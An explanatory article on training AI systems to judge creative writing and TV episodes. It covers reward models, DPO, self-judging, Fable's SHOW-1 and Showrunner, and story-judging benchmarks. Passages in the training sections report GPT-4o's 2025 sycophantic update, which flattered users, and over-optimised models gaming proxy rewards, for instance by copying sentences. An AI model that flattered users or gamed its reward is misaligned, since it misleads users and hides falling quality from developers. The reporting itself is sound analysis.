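# Can AI systems learn to judge the quality of their own creative output from human feedback and self-generated data?

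## What it means for a model to judge its own creative work

Language models can write and grade stories and scripts. Developers can train a model on the grades it gives, so that it learns partly from its own judgments. Researchers have studied such systems mostly on short stories, which people can read and compare in a few minutes.

Suppose an AI system makes episodes of an animated series, and its developer trains it on viewers' ratings. The system can make episodes faster than people can watch them, so the developer also has it rate its own episodes and trains it on those ratings. SHOW-1, a 2023 proposal for AI-made television, outlined a loop like this. The model that produces the episodes is the writer model, and a model that scores a work or picks the better of two is a judge model. When the writer model or a copy of it also acts as the judge, this is self-judging.

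### How people's choices become a score

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole story is the product of the steps:

p(story) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | all earlier tokens)

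Developers set these probabilities by training the model on a very large body of existing text, raising the probability of whatever token came next, regardless of the quality of the writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should recognise a common mistake without making it as often as programmers do. Similarly, a model that writes fiction should recognise clichés without using them as often as human writers do.

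A raw model of this kind continues a request instead of answering it. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a base version of Llama 3.1 completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continuing with governors, gambling law and other scraps of web text. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It includes imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Preference training is the most relevant to fiction, because no program can mark a story right or wrong.

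A model can learn to judge creative work from preference pairs, each consisting of two works for the same prompt and a record of which one somebody preferred. In an early experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a language model continue passages from books by 24 tokens, about a sentence. They paid people to pick the best of four continuations, having found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. After 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. But the labellers were judging cheerfulness or vivid description, not storytelling, and the continuations were much shorter than an episode.

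To learn from such records, a developer trains a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a text. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, links those numbers to choices. For works A and B written for the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose story A scores 2 and story B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the prediction is that readers pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it to minimize the average of −log P(the choice readers made). When the difference is 1, this value is 0.31 for a reader who picked A and 1.31 for a reader who picked B, so wrong predictions move the scores more than right ones.

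The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, and Rafailov and colleagues note that adding any amount to all the scores for one prompt changes no prediction. In the television case, a reward model trained only on pairs has therefore learned which of two versions of an episode viewers would favour, but its scores have no fixed zero to separate a good episode from a bad one.

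The 73% could also describe either a crowd in which every reader wavers or one in which 73% always want A and the rest always want B. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that no set of scores fits a crowd whose preferences run in a circle. For example, viewers might prefer a funny episode to a well-plotted one, the well-plotted one to a moving one, and the moving one to the funny one. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, which seems about right.

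Reinforcement learning puts the score to use. The writer model produces stories for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the writer's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring stories become more probable and those of low-scoring stories less so. The quantity it pushes up, averaged over many stories, is

r(story) − β × log(p(story) / p₀(story))

Here p is the probability under the current writer, and p₀ is the probability under the writer before this round of training. The subtracted term penalizes drift, and β sets its weight. Without the penalty, the writer can start producing text unlike anything the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers judged only style, and the penalty also kept the continuations coherent and on topic by keeping the writer close to the original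 model.

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They worked out which language model would maximise the quantity above, then expressed the reward in terms of that model's own probabilities. Up to a constant for each prompt, r(story) equals β × log(p(story) / p₀(story)). The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Training then raises the probability of the preferred story and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred story and halved that of the other, the difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, and the predicted chance of the preference is two in three. A model trained this way has an implicit score for any story,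 which need not match the rating it would give if asked.

The other way to get a judge is to give a capable language model two stories and instructions, and have it name the better one. A widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the judge to disregard the answers' order and length, which suggests that both can bias such judges. Many developers add a rubric, a written list of criteria. One of Lambert's examples, for a request to suggest museum artefacts, has a hard rule that the answer include exactly five artefacts and a softer principle that the language stimulate curiosity. A judge model can count artefacts, but whether the language stimulates curiosity is close to the developer's original question of whether the writing is good, and adding it to a rubric doesn't answer it.

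### Who supplies the judgement

Developers put these parts together in three main ways, which differ in how much of the training signal comes from people.

A separate reward model can extend people's judgments to new works, but people may supply only a small share of the judgments it learns from. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, trained a reward model for stories on about 100,000 preference pairs. Readers' behaviour decided about 6,000 of these pairs (6%), in which the preferred story was whichever of two human-written stories had more readers. In about 30,000 pairs, the researchers assumed that a human story was better than a language model's deliberately limited rewrite of it. In about 10,000 others, they assumed that a continuation by a model that had seen the human author's text was better than one by a model that had not. They checked each assumption on 20 examples.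 A language model picked the winner in the remaining pairs, which made up more than half of the total.

People are less directly involved when a developer prompts a different model to judge. They write the instructions and any rubric, and earlier human choices shaped the judge during its own post-training, though few of those choices concerned television episodes. Developers are drawn to this method because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and that model-made data have the reverse. Noise largely averages out over many pairs, but a bias shared across the verdicts doesn't, and a writing model trained on them will tend to pick it up.

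In self-judging, the writer and judge have learned from the same data, and all human input except the wording of the judging prompt comes before the loop begins. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a version of this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write 1,000-word stories, with the same model as the starting judge. Even before any correction, the judge's scores correlated positively with those of Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model that stood in for a human expert. So a self-judge can start with some useful signal, at least by another AI's standard, though no human readers graded the stories. In the television case, nobody has watched the second episode, and viewers' ratings of the first affect the system's rating of the second only through what the model learned from them. If the developer later mixes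 in fresh ratings, the arrangement is no longer pure self-judging, and the question becomes how much fresh human judgement enters.

### What a rating of quality could be measuring

"Good" can mean what most readers pick, what experts value, what keeps an audience, or what is creative, and a judge trained on one of these may be poor at the others.

Experts and general readers can disagree about which text is better written. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 experts with master's-level training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by human writers with excerpts by AI models working from a prompt. On writing quality, the odds ratio for choosing the AI text was 0.13 among the experts, roughly an eightfold preference for the human excerpts. Among the general readers it was 1.82, in favour of the AI. A reward model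 trained on the general readers' choices would therefore learn to favour text that one trained on the experts' choices would reject. These were excerpts, though, and a whole story or episode might divide readers differently.

The general readers also disagreed among themselves. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average of such ratings describes hardly any individual reader's judgment. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for treating a group's average as an objective measure of literary quality. It instead groups readers by the features they respond to. One group, mostly lay readers, values readability and varied vocabulary, and a reader who values other features can disagree with them without being mistaken.

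Keeping an audience is also different from being judged good. Readership counts, minutes watched and returns for the next episode record what people did, so they are easy to collect on a large scale. But they also reflect promotion, the author's fame and the time of release, and a cliffhanger can bring back viewers who would have given the episode a low mark. *StoryAlign* trains on readership counts as if they recorded which story readers thought better.

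Creativity usually means novelty together with value, a definition that Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, take from earlier psychological work. Without the requirement of value, a story with its words in random order could count as creative. They tested judge models on pairs made up of a story and a scrambled copy of it. Every model passed when asked which text was better, but every model that had gone through post-training failed when asked which was more creative, and one picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The judges were small, with seven billion parameters, and far behind the leading models of 2026, which may not fail in the same way. Still, the result shows that a judge model can answer differently when asked which text is "better" and which is "more creative", so a developer has to choose which question to ask.

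### Training without an answer key

When researchers report that a judge model is accurate about stories, they mean that it agrees with certain people about a certain question. A program can check a sum against the correct answer, but there was no correct answer when Lambert printed two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asked which was better. Even people who share an understanding of the task disagree. Ziegler and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions themselves, yet when choosing among four cheerful continuations or four summaries, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on the cheerful continuations.

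Since the judgement that matters isn't available for every story, training uses a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. This can be a reward model's output, a self-judge's verdict or direct approval from users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts and fuelled anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it conceded, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Although the clicks came from real people, they were not a good measure of what served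 those people over time, and a rating given at the closing credits has the same weakness.

Over-optimisation is training a model past the point where real quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. It differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that learned to copy whole sentences, because the labellers seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. A model that writes fiction might similarly be rewarded for a vivid opening image or a wistful last line until every story has one.

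The proxy reward rises both before and after the turning point, so a developer who watches only that score can't see the quality fall. Ye and Benton had the stronger model re-grade the stories at intervals and found that their self-judged writing model passed the turning point within a few hundred training steps.

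## Television episodes: the SHOW-1 proposal and AI-made series since

In the summer of 2023, while Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike, a San Francisco company called Fable Studio released AI-made scenes in the style of the animated comedy *South Park*. Fable, which had started out making virtual-reality films, had no connection with the show's creators. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Maas, Carey and colleagues explained how the system worked and what the company hoped to add. They used the name SHOW-1 for a model they planned to train later on data from a particular show. Some news coverage used the name for the whole system, so the plan was easy to mistake for a finished product.

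### What Fable built

Fable's system started from a simulation in which characters have backstories, relationships and needs, as in the computer game *The Sims*. A language model turned a character's day into a short reflection, such as the thoughts of a depressed college student. Fable wanted the simulated events to supply material for plots, but its prompts for the *South Park* scenes took little more from the simulation than the time of day and the location's name. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that wrote the dialogue, needed little else because it had already learned about the show from transcripts in its training data.

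The user supplied the plot by typing a synopsis and usually the main events of each of 14 scenes. For each scene, GPT-4 wrote a title from one prompt and the dialogue from another, with summaries of earlier scenes to keep the story moving. The output specified a location, a cast and each character's lines. Other programs placed the characters, set the camera angles and spoke the lines in voices that Fable had cloned in advance. Two image models, which Fable had trained on about 1,200 characters and 600 backgrounds from the show, generated new characters and sets. Each scene took up to a minute to generate and had to run for about a minute and a half so that 14 scenes would fill a regular 22-minute episode.

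Fable used prompt chaining, in which a program feeds the output of one prompt into the next, and at some steps it had GPT-4 critique its own previous output. If a draft fell short, the system could try again. This is self-judging on a small scale, but the critiques affected only the current draft. Fable never changed GPT-4's parameters, so critiques of one scene did not improve the model's writing in the next episode.

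Maas and colleagues give no figures on how often the critic rejected a draft or whether its objections improved the scenes. They consider language models capable enough to act as the critic, and mention that self-criticism could greatly improve performance on math problems, but those have checkable answers, unlike jokes.

The SHOW-1 researchers were less confident about larger plot devices. They considered reversals, foreshadowing and cliffhangers difficult to evaluate inside a prompt chain, and thought that users with no background in writing would find them just as difficult. They proposed using a programmed "dramatic operator" to insert the devices instead, for example by putting a reversal at a set point in an act, a scene or an exchange of dialogue. This ensures that the episode has a reversal, but someone still has to judge whether it works.

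### What Fable only proposed

Fable planned to have users judge a scene or an episode after watching it, and to use those judgements for reinforcement learning. The 2023 system had no such training, but Maas and colleagues hoped that with enough of it, the system could generate full episodes automatically.

Maas and colleagues chose to hide the system's discarded drafts from the user because they thought that constantly having to accept or reject outputs makes generative tools feel like slot machines. But the user would then never compare two versions of a scene, and reward models usually learn from such comparisons.

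SHOW-1 was meant to learn a show's "dramatic fingerprint", the habits of structure and tone that make its episodes recognisable. Maas and colleagues thought finished screenplays didn't contain enough information for this because they leave out timing, characters' emotional states, discussions in the writers' room and directors' notes. Users would supply some of the missing information by making, refining and rating episodes, and Fable would train a model for that show on the results. In one hypothetical example, a user makes Cartman, the hot-headed boy in *South Park*, shy and naive over several episodes. A model that learned from this user would get better at pleasing them, which is a different aim from predicting what viewers in general will like.

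Maas and colleagues did not propose training the writer model on its own critic's verdicts, a further step that would remove people's ratings from the process. They also did not measure the judging ability of GPT-4 or of a trained judge. Their only performance comparison is between the response times of GPT-4 and the faster GPT-3.5. Their discussion of human feedback includes a chart of IMDb ratings for real *South Park* episodes, but they do not report training anything on those ratings.

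Fable worried that the episodes would all feel alike. It cited the game researcher Kate Compton's image of a generator that makes 10,000 bowls of oatmeal, each slightly different and none memorable. Once viewers recognise the pattern, they expect no surprises from the next episode. In response, Fable planned to have the simulation keep supplying new events and to limit output to one 22-minute episode every three hours. The limit delays when viewers notice the pattern but does not make the episodes more varied. It also means a single simulation can produce only eight episodes a day, which slows the collection of the ratings that the plan depends on.

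### Doubts about the demonstration

The Decoder's *AI-generated South Park episode may be a hoax* lists the reasons some people suspected a prank: an address on a nonexistent Baudrillard Drive, AI-made staff portraits, and a chief executive whose name looked like an anagram of Jean Baudrillard, the French philosopher of simulation. Fable Studio and its co-founder, Edward Saatchi, were real, though. An invented staff page also doesn't show how much of an episode the software made by itself.

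Fable's demonstrations to the press are more useful on that point. A reporter suggested a plot in which an AI tries to take *South Park* from its creators, and Axios' *AI grabs "South Park" director's chair* describes the five-minute result as plausible and sometimes clever, with rough edges. Saatchi's team had first searched the internet for images and audio of the reporter and the show's creators so that all three could appear as characters, which means people did some of the work of turning the idea into an episode. Axios does not report how many versions Fable made or who chose the one it showed. Those details matter more for judging, because if a staff member picked the best of ten, a human judged the output.

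The length of the 2023 material is a little uncertain. The Decoder reports that Fable made a complete 22-minute episode, while TheWrap later described the release as an 11-minute compilation of nine episodes, which would make each one little more than a minute long. The difference matters because a story is much easier to keep coherent for a minute than across 14 scenes.

### The Showrunner platform

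Fable developed the system into Showrunner, a service on which people make their own animated scenes. According to ETCentric, about 100 people had taken part as of 2024, and users whose work was chosen by a jury could receive screen credits and a share of any revenue. Fable was therefore relying on people at the time to tell good episodes from bad.

In 2025 Fable opened the service to the public and announced an investment of undisclosed size from Amazon. Animation Magazine reports that the money came from Amazon's Alexa Fund. GamesBeat's *Amazon invests in Fable’s Showrunner ‘Netflix of AI’ interactive streaming platform* reports that the service runs on a new model, SHOW-2, and that 10,000 people took part in the early test. The main show was *Exit Valley*, a satire of technology executives. Users could describe a scene in detail, or click a button to have the model generate what came next.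 TheWrap's *Amazon Invests in Fable, Company Behind ‘Netflix of AI’ Streaming Platform* reports that episodes could last up to 22 minutes.

Users and SHOW-2 write these episodes together, in varying proportions, and users judge the results by keeping, remaking or sharing them. Fable could in principle record those choices and train on them, much as the 2023 paper envisaged. Neither GamesBeat nor TheWrap reports that it does, and Fable does not appear to have published any comparison of a model's judgments with its users'. At the launch, the company emphasised the *South Park* episodes' 80 million views, but view counts do not measure how good viewers thought the episodes were.

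### Series with human writers

Other makers have used AI mainly for pictures. In December 2025 a Turkish public channel began showing *Game Hunters*, an animated series. Its makers generated 60,000 seconds of video to get 3,900 seconds on screen, or about one second in fifteen (Mammadov, 2025, *Turkish AI-generated animated series "Game Hunters" debuts on TRT Avaz*). The rejected footage might help to train a model to judge quality, since much of it must consist of alternatives to shots that the makers preferred. However, the model would learn about images and not much about stories.

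*Castle Walls*, a historical drama in two 15-minute episodes, appeared on Amazon's Prime Video worldwide on 12 August 2026. Its producer, AI Yapım, belongs to the Turkish television company Ay Yapım and promoted the series as fully AI-generated. But according to the launch text carried by todotvnews (2026), two experienced television writers, Kerem Deren and Çisil Hazal Tenim, wrote the script, and the human team made all creative decisions, including editorial judgements. Uçar (2026), in *Yapay zekalı ilk Türk dizisi "Castle Walls" yayında*, lists ChatGPT among the tools, used to work on prompts and enrich creative ideas. Uçar also lists AI programs for voice-over and dubbing, whereas the launch text credits human voice artists in every language. Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back*, describes AI as doing much of the visual work, which is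 probably the safer summary.

Coverage of *Castle Walls* is mostly about how the studio made it and what it means for the business. Amazon's decision to stream it was a kind of judgement, but streaming companies choose series for many reasons besides quality, and the launch reports contain no viewer ratings.

Reviewers did judge *No Big Deal*, a British sitcom about venture capitalists released on YouTube in September 2026. ModeLabs.ai, a studio that specialises in visuals for online shops and for fashion and lifestyle brands, generated the characters, locations and performances. Token Runner's *The All-AI Sitcom* (2026) quotes a promotional page on which the studio calls the show "written, produced and performed entirely using AI", but the launch release names Andrew Dickinson as the writer. In Perspective Media's *Sitcom produced entirely by AI is released on YouTube* (2026), Dickinson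 says that the script went through more than 65 rewrites during production, and that he still laughed at the characters and hoped audiences would too.

Most critics disliked the episode. The Guardian's reviewer gave it no stars and, in a passage that Token Runner quotes, likened the investors to waxworks that talk like a satnav. West-Knights, in *AI television is here. And it sucks*, asked whether artificial performances would ever match real ones. Pearl (2026), in *British Sitcom Episode Is Fully AI-Generated, Sucks*, also disliked the plot, comparing it to a beginner's pilot that looks fine as index cards on a table. A person wrote the plot, so these reviews are poor evidence about AI writing, though they do suggest that good-looking AI visuals can't rescue a weak script and may make it harder to sit through. Dickinson's loyalty to the characters after 65 rewrites is a reminder that people,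 like language models, can favour their own work.

All the reviewers knew that they were watching AI-made work. PC Gamer's writer, who found Showrunner's scenes bleak, monotone and ugly, admitted expecting as much. Maas and colleagues had already written in 2023 that people generally think less of AI-made work, and guessed that its perceived value would rise if Steven Spielberg had generated it. If they are right, ratings of openly AI-made episodes partly measure attitudes to AI, and a reward model trained on those ratings could not separate these attitudes from the quality of the episodes.

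### Why an episode is hard to learn from

Viewers usually rate an episode once, at the end, as a whole. If they love an episode for its eleventh scene, reinforcement learning on that score also reinforces a dull fourth scene. Working out which parts led to the score is called the credit-assignment problem.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how closely an episode's rating reflects the quality of any one scene. Suppose the rating is the average quality of the episode's 14 scenes, the scenes vary independently and by the same amount, and the viewer is perfectly consistent. Each scene then accounts for 1/14 of the variation in ratings, or about 7%, and the correlation between one scene's quality and the episode's rating is 1/√14, or about 0.27. If half the variation in ratings comes instead from viewers' moods and tastes, the correlation falls to 1/√28, or about 0.19. A developer would then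 need about twice as many rated episodes to detect one scene's effect, because the number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation.

Given enough episodes, it is possible to tell the dull scenes from the good ones, because they don't always occur together. However, scenes aren't independent. A clue planted in the third scene is worth nothing if it isn't used in the twelfth, and a reversal depends on what earlier scenes have led the audience to believe. Rating each scene would give the writer model more frequent feedback but miss these connections. This may be why Maas and colleagues found foreshadowing and reversals so hard to evaluate in a chain of prompts that works scene by scene.

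The rating also covers several media at once. In Fable's system GPT-4 wrote the words, but a viewer would have judged the drawing, the voices and the timing along with them. If a cloned voice ruins a joke by stressing the wrong word, the script's score goes down. A judge model that reads only the script can't detect the mistake, while one that is given the whole episode has to process far more, since 22 minutes at 24 frames a second is 31,680 frames, plus the sound. A rating of *Castle Walls* could be misread for the same reason. According to GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore for its first fully AI-generated television*, the studio built the first episode shot by shot with an older technique and used more advanced tools for the second. A viewer who preferred the second episode might have done so for its pictures rather than its story.

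An episode's rating also depends on the episodes before it. A shy Cartman is funny mainly to people who remember the old Cartman. A cliffhanger may lower the rating of its own episode and raise the rating of the next. Fable's oatmeal problem also makes judging harder. A viewer who has seen 49 similar episodes will mark down the fiftieth, but a judge model that scores each episode by itself would give it the same mark as the first. By the fiftieth episode, the people who disliked the show have probably stopped watching, so the remaining ratings come from people who like it.

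All this would matter less if ratings were plentiful, but episodes take a long time to watch. One experiment in training a model to write stories used about 100,000 graded samples. Watching that many 22-minute episodes would take about 36,700 hours, or nearly 18 years for one viewer at 40 hours a week.

Some early experiments with language models used less feedback. OpenAI used 60,000 human labels for the summariser that Ziegler and colleagues describe, and 5,000 for their sentence-long continuations. But 5,000 choices among four episodes would involve 20,000 episodes and take about ten months of continuous viewing, and the task would be much harder to teach than a cheerful tone. Current models start with far more knowledge of television, so they might need fewer labels, though how many fewer is unknown.

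A platform can divide the viewing and rating among its users. If each of Showrunner's 10,000 early users watched ten different episodes, they would cover 100,000 episodes in total, and each user would spend less than four hours. Each episode would then have only one rating, quite possibly from the person whose prompt produced it. If viewers agree as little as the general readers of short excerpts did, single ratings would be mostly noise. Averages over many viewers are less noisy, but they exist mainly for conventional series, which have far fewer episodes. *South Park* had 325 when Fable wrote its paper. A developer could form 52,650 pairs from those episodes, but the pairs would all reuse the same 325 average ratings, and they would compare episodes with different premises, not two treatments of one premise.

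### Testing a judge of episodes

News reports and reviews are good evidence about who made a series. They can establish that people wrote *Castle Walls* and *No Big Deal*, whatever the advertising suggests, and that a large streaming service will carry AI-made drama. But they are nearly useless for estimating how often a judge model would agree with viewers, because each report covers one production, often in its maker's words, and viewers never see what the makers rejected. If a model rejected a wonderful episode and kept a mediocre one, reviewers would see only the mediocre one.

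Production records would be more useful. For example, the many drafts of *No Big Deal* are versions of a single script, so readers could compare an early draft with a late one, and researchers could check whether a judge model preferred the same drafts. Training the judge to prefer later drafts without consulting readers would be a mistake, because the judge would learn what satisfied Dickinson, and the critics disliked the draft that satisfied Dickinson most.

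No maker of these series appears to have published a test of this kind, and there seems to be no public comparison of model judges with viewers on complete screenplays or long video either. Such a test would be fairly practical, because testing a judge takes far less viewing than training one. Suppose researchers generated 100 pairs of 22-minute episodes, each pair from the same synopsis, and had one person watch each pair and choose between them. That would take about 73 hours of viewing, or about 370 with five viewers per pair to average out some of their disagreements. A judge model that guessed would match about 50 of the 100 choices, with a standard error of 5, so 60 matches would be reasonable evidence of some skill.

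## How well trained judges agree with readers about stories

Researchers have run several tests like this on short stories, counting how often a judge model picks the same winner as people who compared the stories. Most test a judge that is separate from the model that writes. A developer who has trained a writer model on readers' preferences might hope to do without a separate judge, because that training also gives the model a kind of built-in judge.

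### The judge inside a writer model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives a writer model an implicit reward for any story, equal to β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the story's probability. Small changes in the probability of each token add up. If training makes every token of a 500-token story 1% more probable, the whole story becomes about 145 times as probable. With a β of 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.1 × log 145, or about 0.5. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives it a 62% chance of being preferred to a story whose probability has not changed.

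*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this built-in judge, called an implicit reward model, with an ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text. Both started from the same language models and learned from the same pairs. Earlier work had found implicit reward models less accurate. Some researchers suspected this was because raising a story's implicit reward means making the model more likely to write that story, so the model might have to learn to write well before it could judge well.

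Razin and colleagues proved that a model's ability to rank answers correctly does not guarantee that it can produce correct ones reliably. They considered tasks with correct and incorrect answers, where a judge must score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. An implicit reward model can meet this standard even if training has multiplied its chance of producing a correct answer by no more than exp(δ/β). If δ is 1 and β is 0.5, that factor is about 7.4. A model that initially answered correctly once in a million attempts could then rank all answers properly while succeeding only about seven times in a million.

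They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit judge ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it could not produce any valid routes. The theorem applies to fiction only by analogy, because stories have no set of correct answers, but it suggests that a model could learn to recognise a good episode before it can write one.

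Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to wording. When an ordinary reward model learns from one pair, the score of a new text changes roughly in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

where h is the internal representation of a text with its prompt, and the dot product measures similarity. These representations capture a good deal of meaning, so a new story that resembles the preferred one gains even if it uses different words. The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the texts share. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making "furious" more likely after "she was" can make "livid" less likely. Training on a story can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

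In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, then reworded the replies. The ordinary models still ranked all of them correctly, while the implicit ones got about 2% right, far worse than guessing. The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, a large collection of chat responses with preferences from an AI judge, where the ordinary models scored 75.2% on new examples and the implicit ones 64.6%. The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on, scoring 72.0% against 62.1%, so the word "poor" is a little too sweeping.

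None of these experiments used stories, and the largest model had eight billion parameters. But a judge that relies on wording seems especially risky for fiction, because it may reward phrases that viewers liked before. Razin and colleagues also trained a model to answer "Yes" when asked whether a response is good, and it behaved much like the ordinary reward model. A developer who wants one network to both write and judge would probably do better to train it to answer that question than to rely on its probabilities.

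### What Reddit votes can teach

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, people post short stories in reply to prompts, and readers upvote the ones they like. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as the winner. Stories posted earlier have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a clear gap between the two totals. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

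This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer test pairs. The test stories average 550 words. The filtering seems to have been worth the lost data, because small reward models trained on much larger, loosely filtered sets levelled off at 65% to 70% on the test. One of them had mostly learned to pick the longer story.

Fein and colleagues first tested ten language models that had not been trained on the LitBench pairs and worked from instructions alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, agreeing with the votes 73% of the time, while a Llama model with eight billion parameters agreed 58% of the time. After training on the pairs, a Llama model of that size reached 78%, ahead of all ten. The standard error on 2,480 pairs is a little under one percentage point, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because many stories appear in several pairs. A 20-point gain is still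 far too large to be luck, so the small model learned a lot from the votes about what the voters liked.

Another version, trained to name the better story as "A" or "B", also reached 78%. When Fein and colleagues trained it to write out its reasons first, its accuracy fell to 72%.

The trained judge did much worse on stories written by models. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used the judge to pick the best and worst for each prompt, and asked 46 crowd workers to choose between the two. The workers chose the judge's top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This should have been an easy comparison, since the judge had ranked the two stories first and last out of 64. The result is weak evidence that the judge works on model-written stories, though Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation. On five other sets of writing comparisons, largely of edited,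 model-written text, the same judge scored between 47% and 67%, with only one score above 54%.

### Choosing one story from four

Xia and colleagues, whose training pairs came partly from readership counts, also built StoryRMB, a test of 1,133 sets, each with a premise and four stories. The judge has to pick the story labelled best. The stories average about 3,000 words, much closer to the length of an episode script than LitBench's stories are. GPT-4o did best among the existing judges, picking the right story 66.3% of the time. Seven of the eight existing reward models scored below 33%, and four of those did worse than guessing.

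Xia and colleagues then trained two small models, both called StoryReward, on their pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%. The version built on Llama 3.1 rose from 24.3% to 61.4%, still below GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of sets that each of four judges got right, grouped by the criterion on which the winning story stood out most.

| Judge | All sets | Creativity | Coherence | Fluency | Characterisation | Relevance |
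|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (best existing reward model) | 49.7 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 44.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, no story training | 53.5 | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.4 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 63.7 | 63.4 | 73.3 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| StoryReward (Qwen version) | 75.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 69.1 |

The existing judges did best on fluency. Training helped the Qwen model least there and most on creativity, where it gained almost 26 points.

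GPT-4o's 66% on StoryRMB and Claude's 73% on LitBench aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 25% on StoryRMB, where the judge chooses among four stories, and 50% on LitBench, where it chooses between two. The Bradley–Terry formula can roughly convert between them. With four stories, the chance of picking A is exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of the same term for all four. If the three losing stories are equally good, a judge that picks the winner among four 66.3% of the time would pick it over a single rival about 86% of the time, and a 75.0% judge would do so 90% of the time. Under the same assumption, LitBench's 73% and 78% correspond to only 47% and 54% in a choice among four. So either StoryRMB's stories are easier to tell apart, or its labels are closer to the choices language models already make.

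Existing reward models did much worse on sets where the winning story was written by a human and the other three by models, so they seem to favour model-written stories. Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own text, may partly explain this. StoryReward did better on these sets, but it may have the opposite bias. It tended to choose stories with many very short and very long sentences, a pattern typical of human prose, and this tendency was stronger when its choice was wrong. Xia and colleagues had earlier trained a reward model to prefer human-written stories over model-written ones. It scored below 30%, probably because it had learned to recognise human prose instead of good stories.

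The researchers also tested StoryReward in best-of-N selection, where a developer generates N works and keeps the one with the highest score. Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two people independently ranked each group, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. Each reward model picked one story from each group. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward's pick was the lower-ranked one in fewer than 30% of cases. This test is more convincing than the main benchmark because people did all the ranking. But most of the other models had done poorly on StoryRMB, and beating them doesn't show how close StoryReward's picks came to the best of the 16 stories.

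### What the labels measure

Upvotes show what the readers of one forum enjoyed. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, social dynamics and an author's reputation affect the votes. When they read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. In one winning story, with a 50-word limit, a singer bows to applause, then opens the microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. Their statistical analysis linked winning to characters' inner thoughts, wit and warm family scenes, and losing to long explanations of a fictional world. These are plausible signs of quality, but a simple model based on such features predicted only 61% of the winners. A judge trained on these votes would probably be better at judging sitcoms than slow historical dramas.

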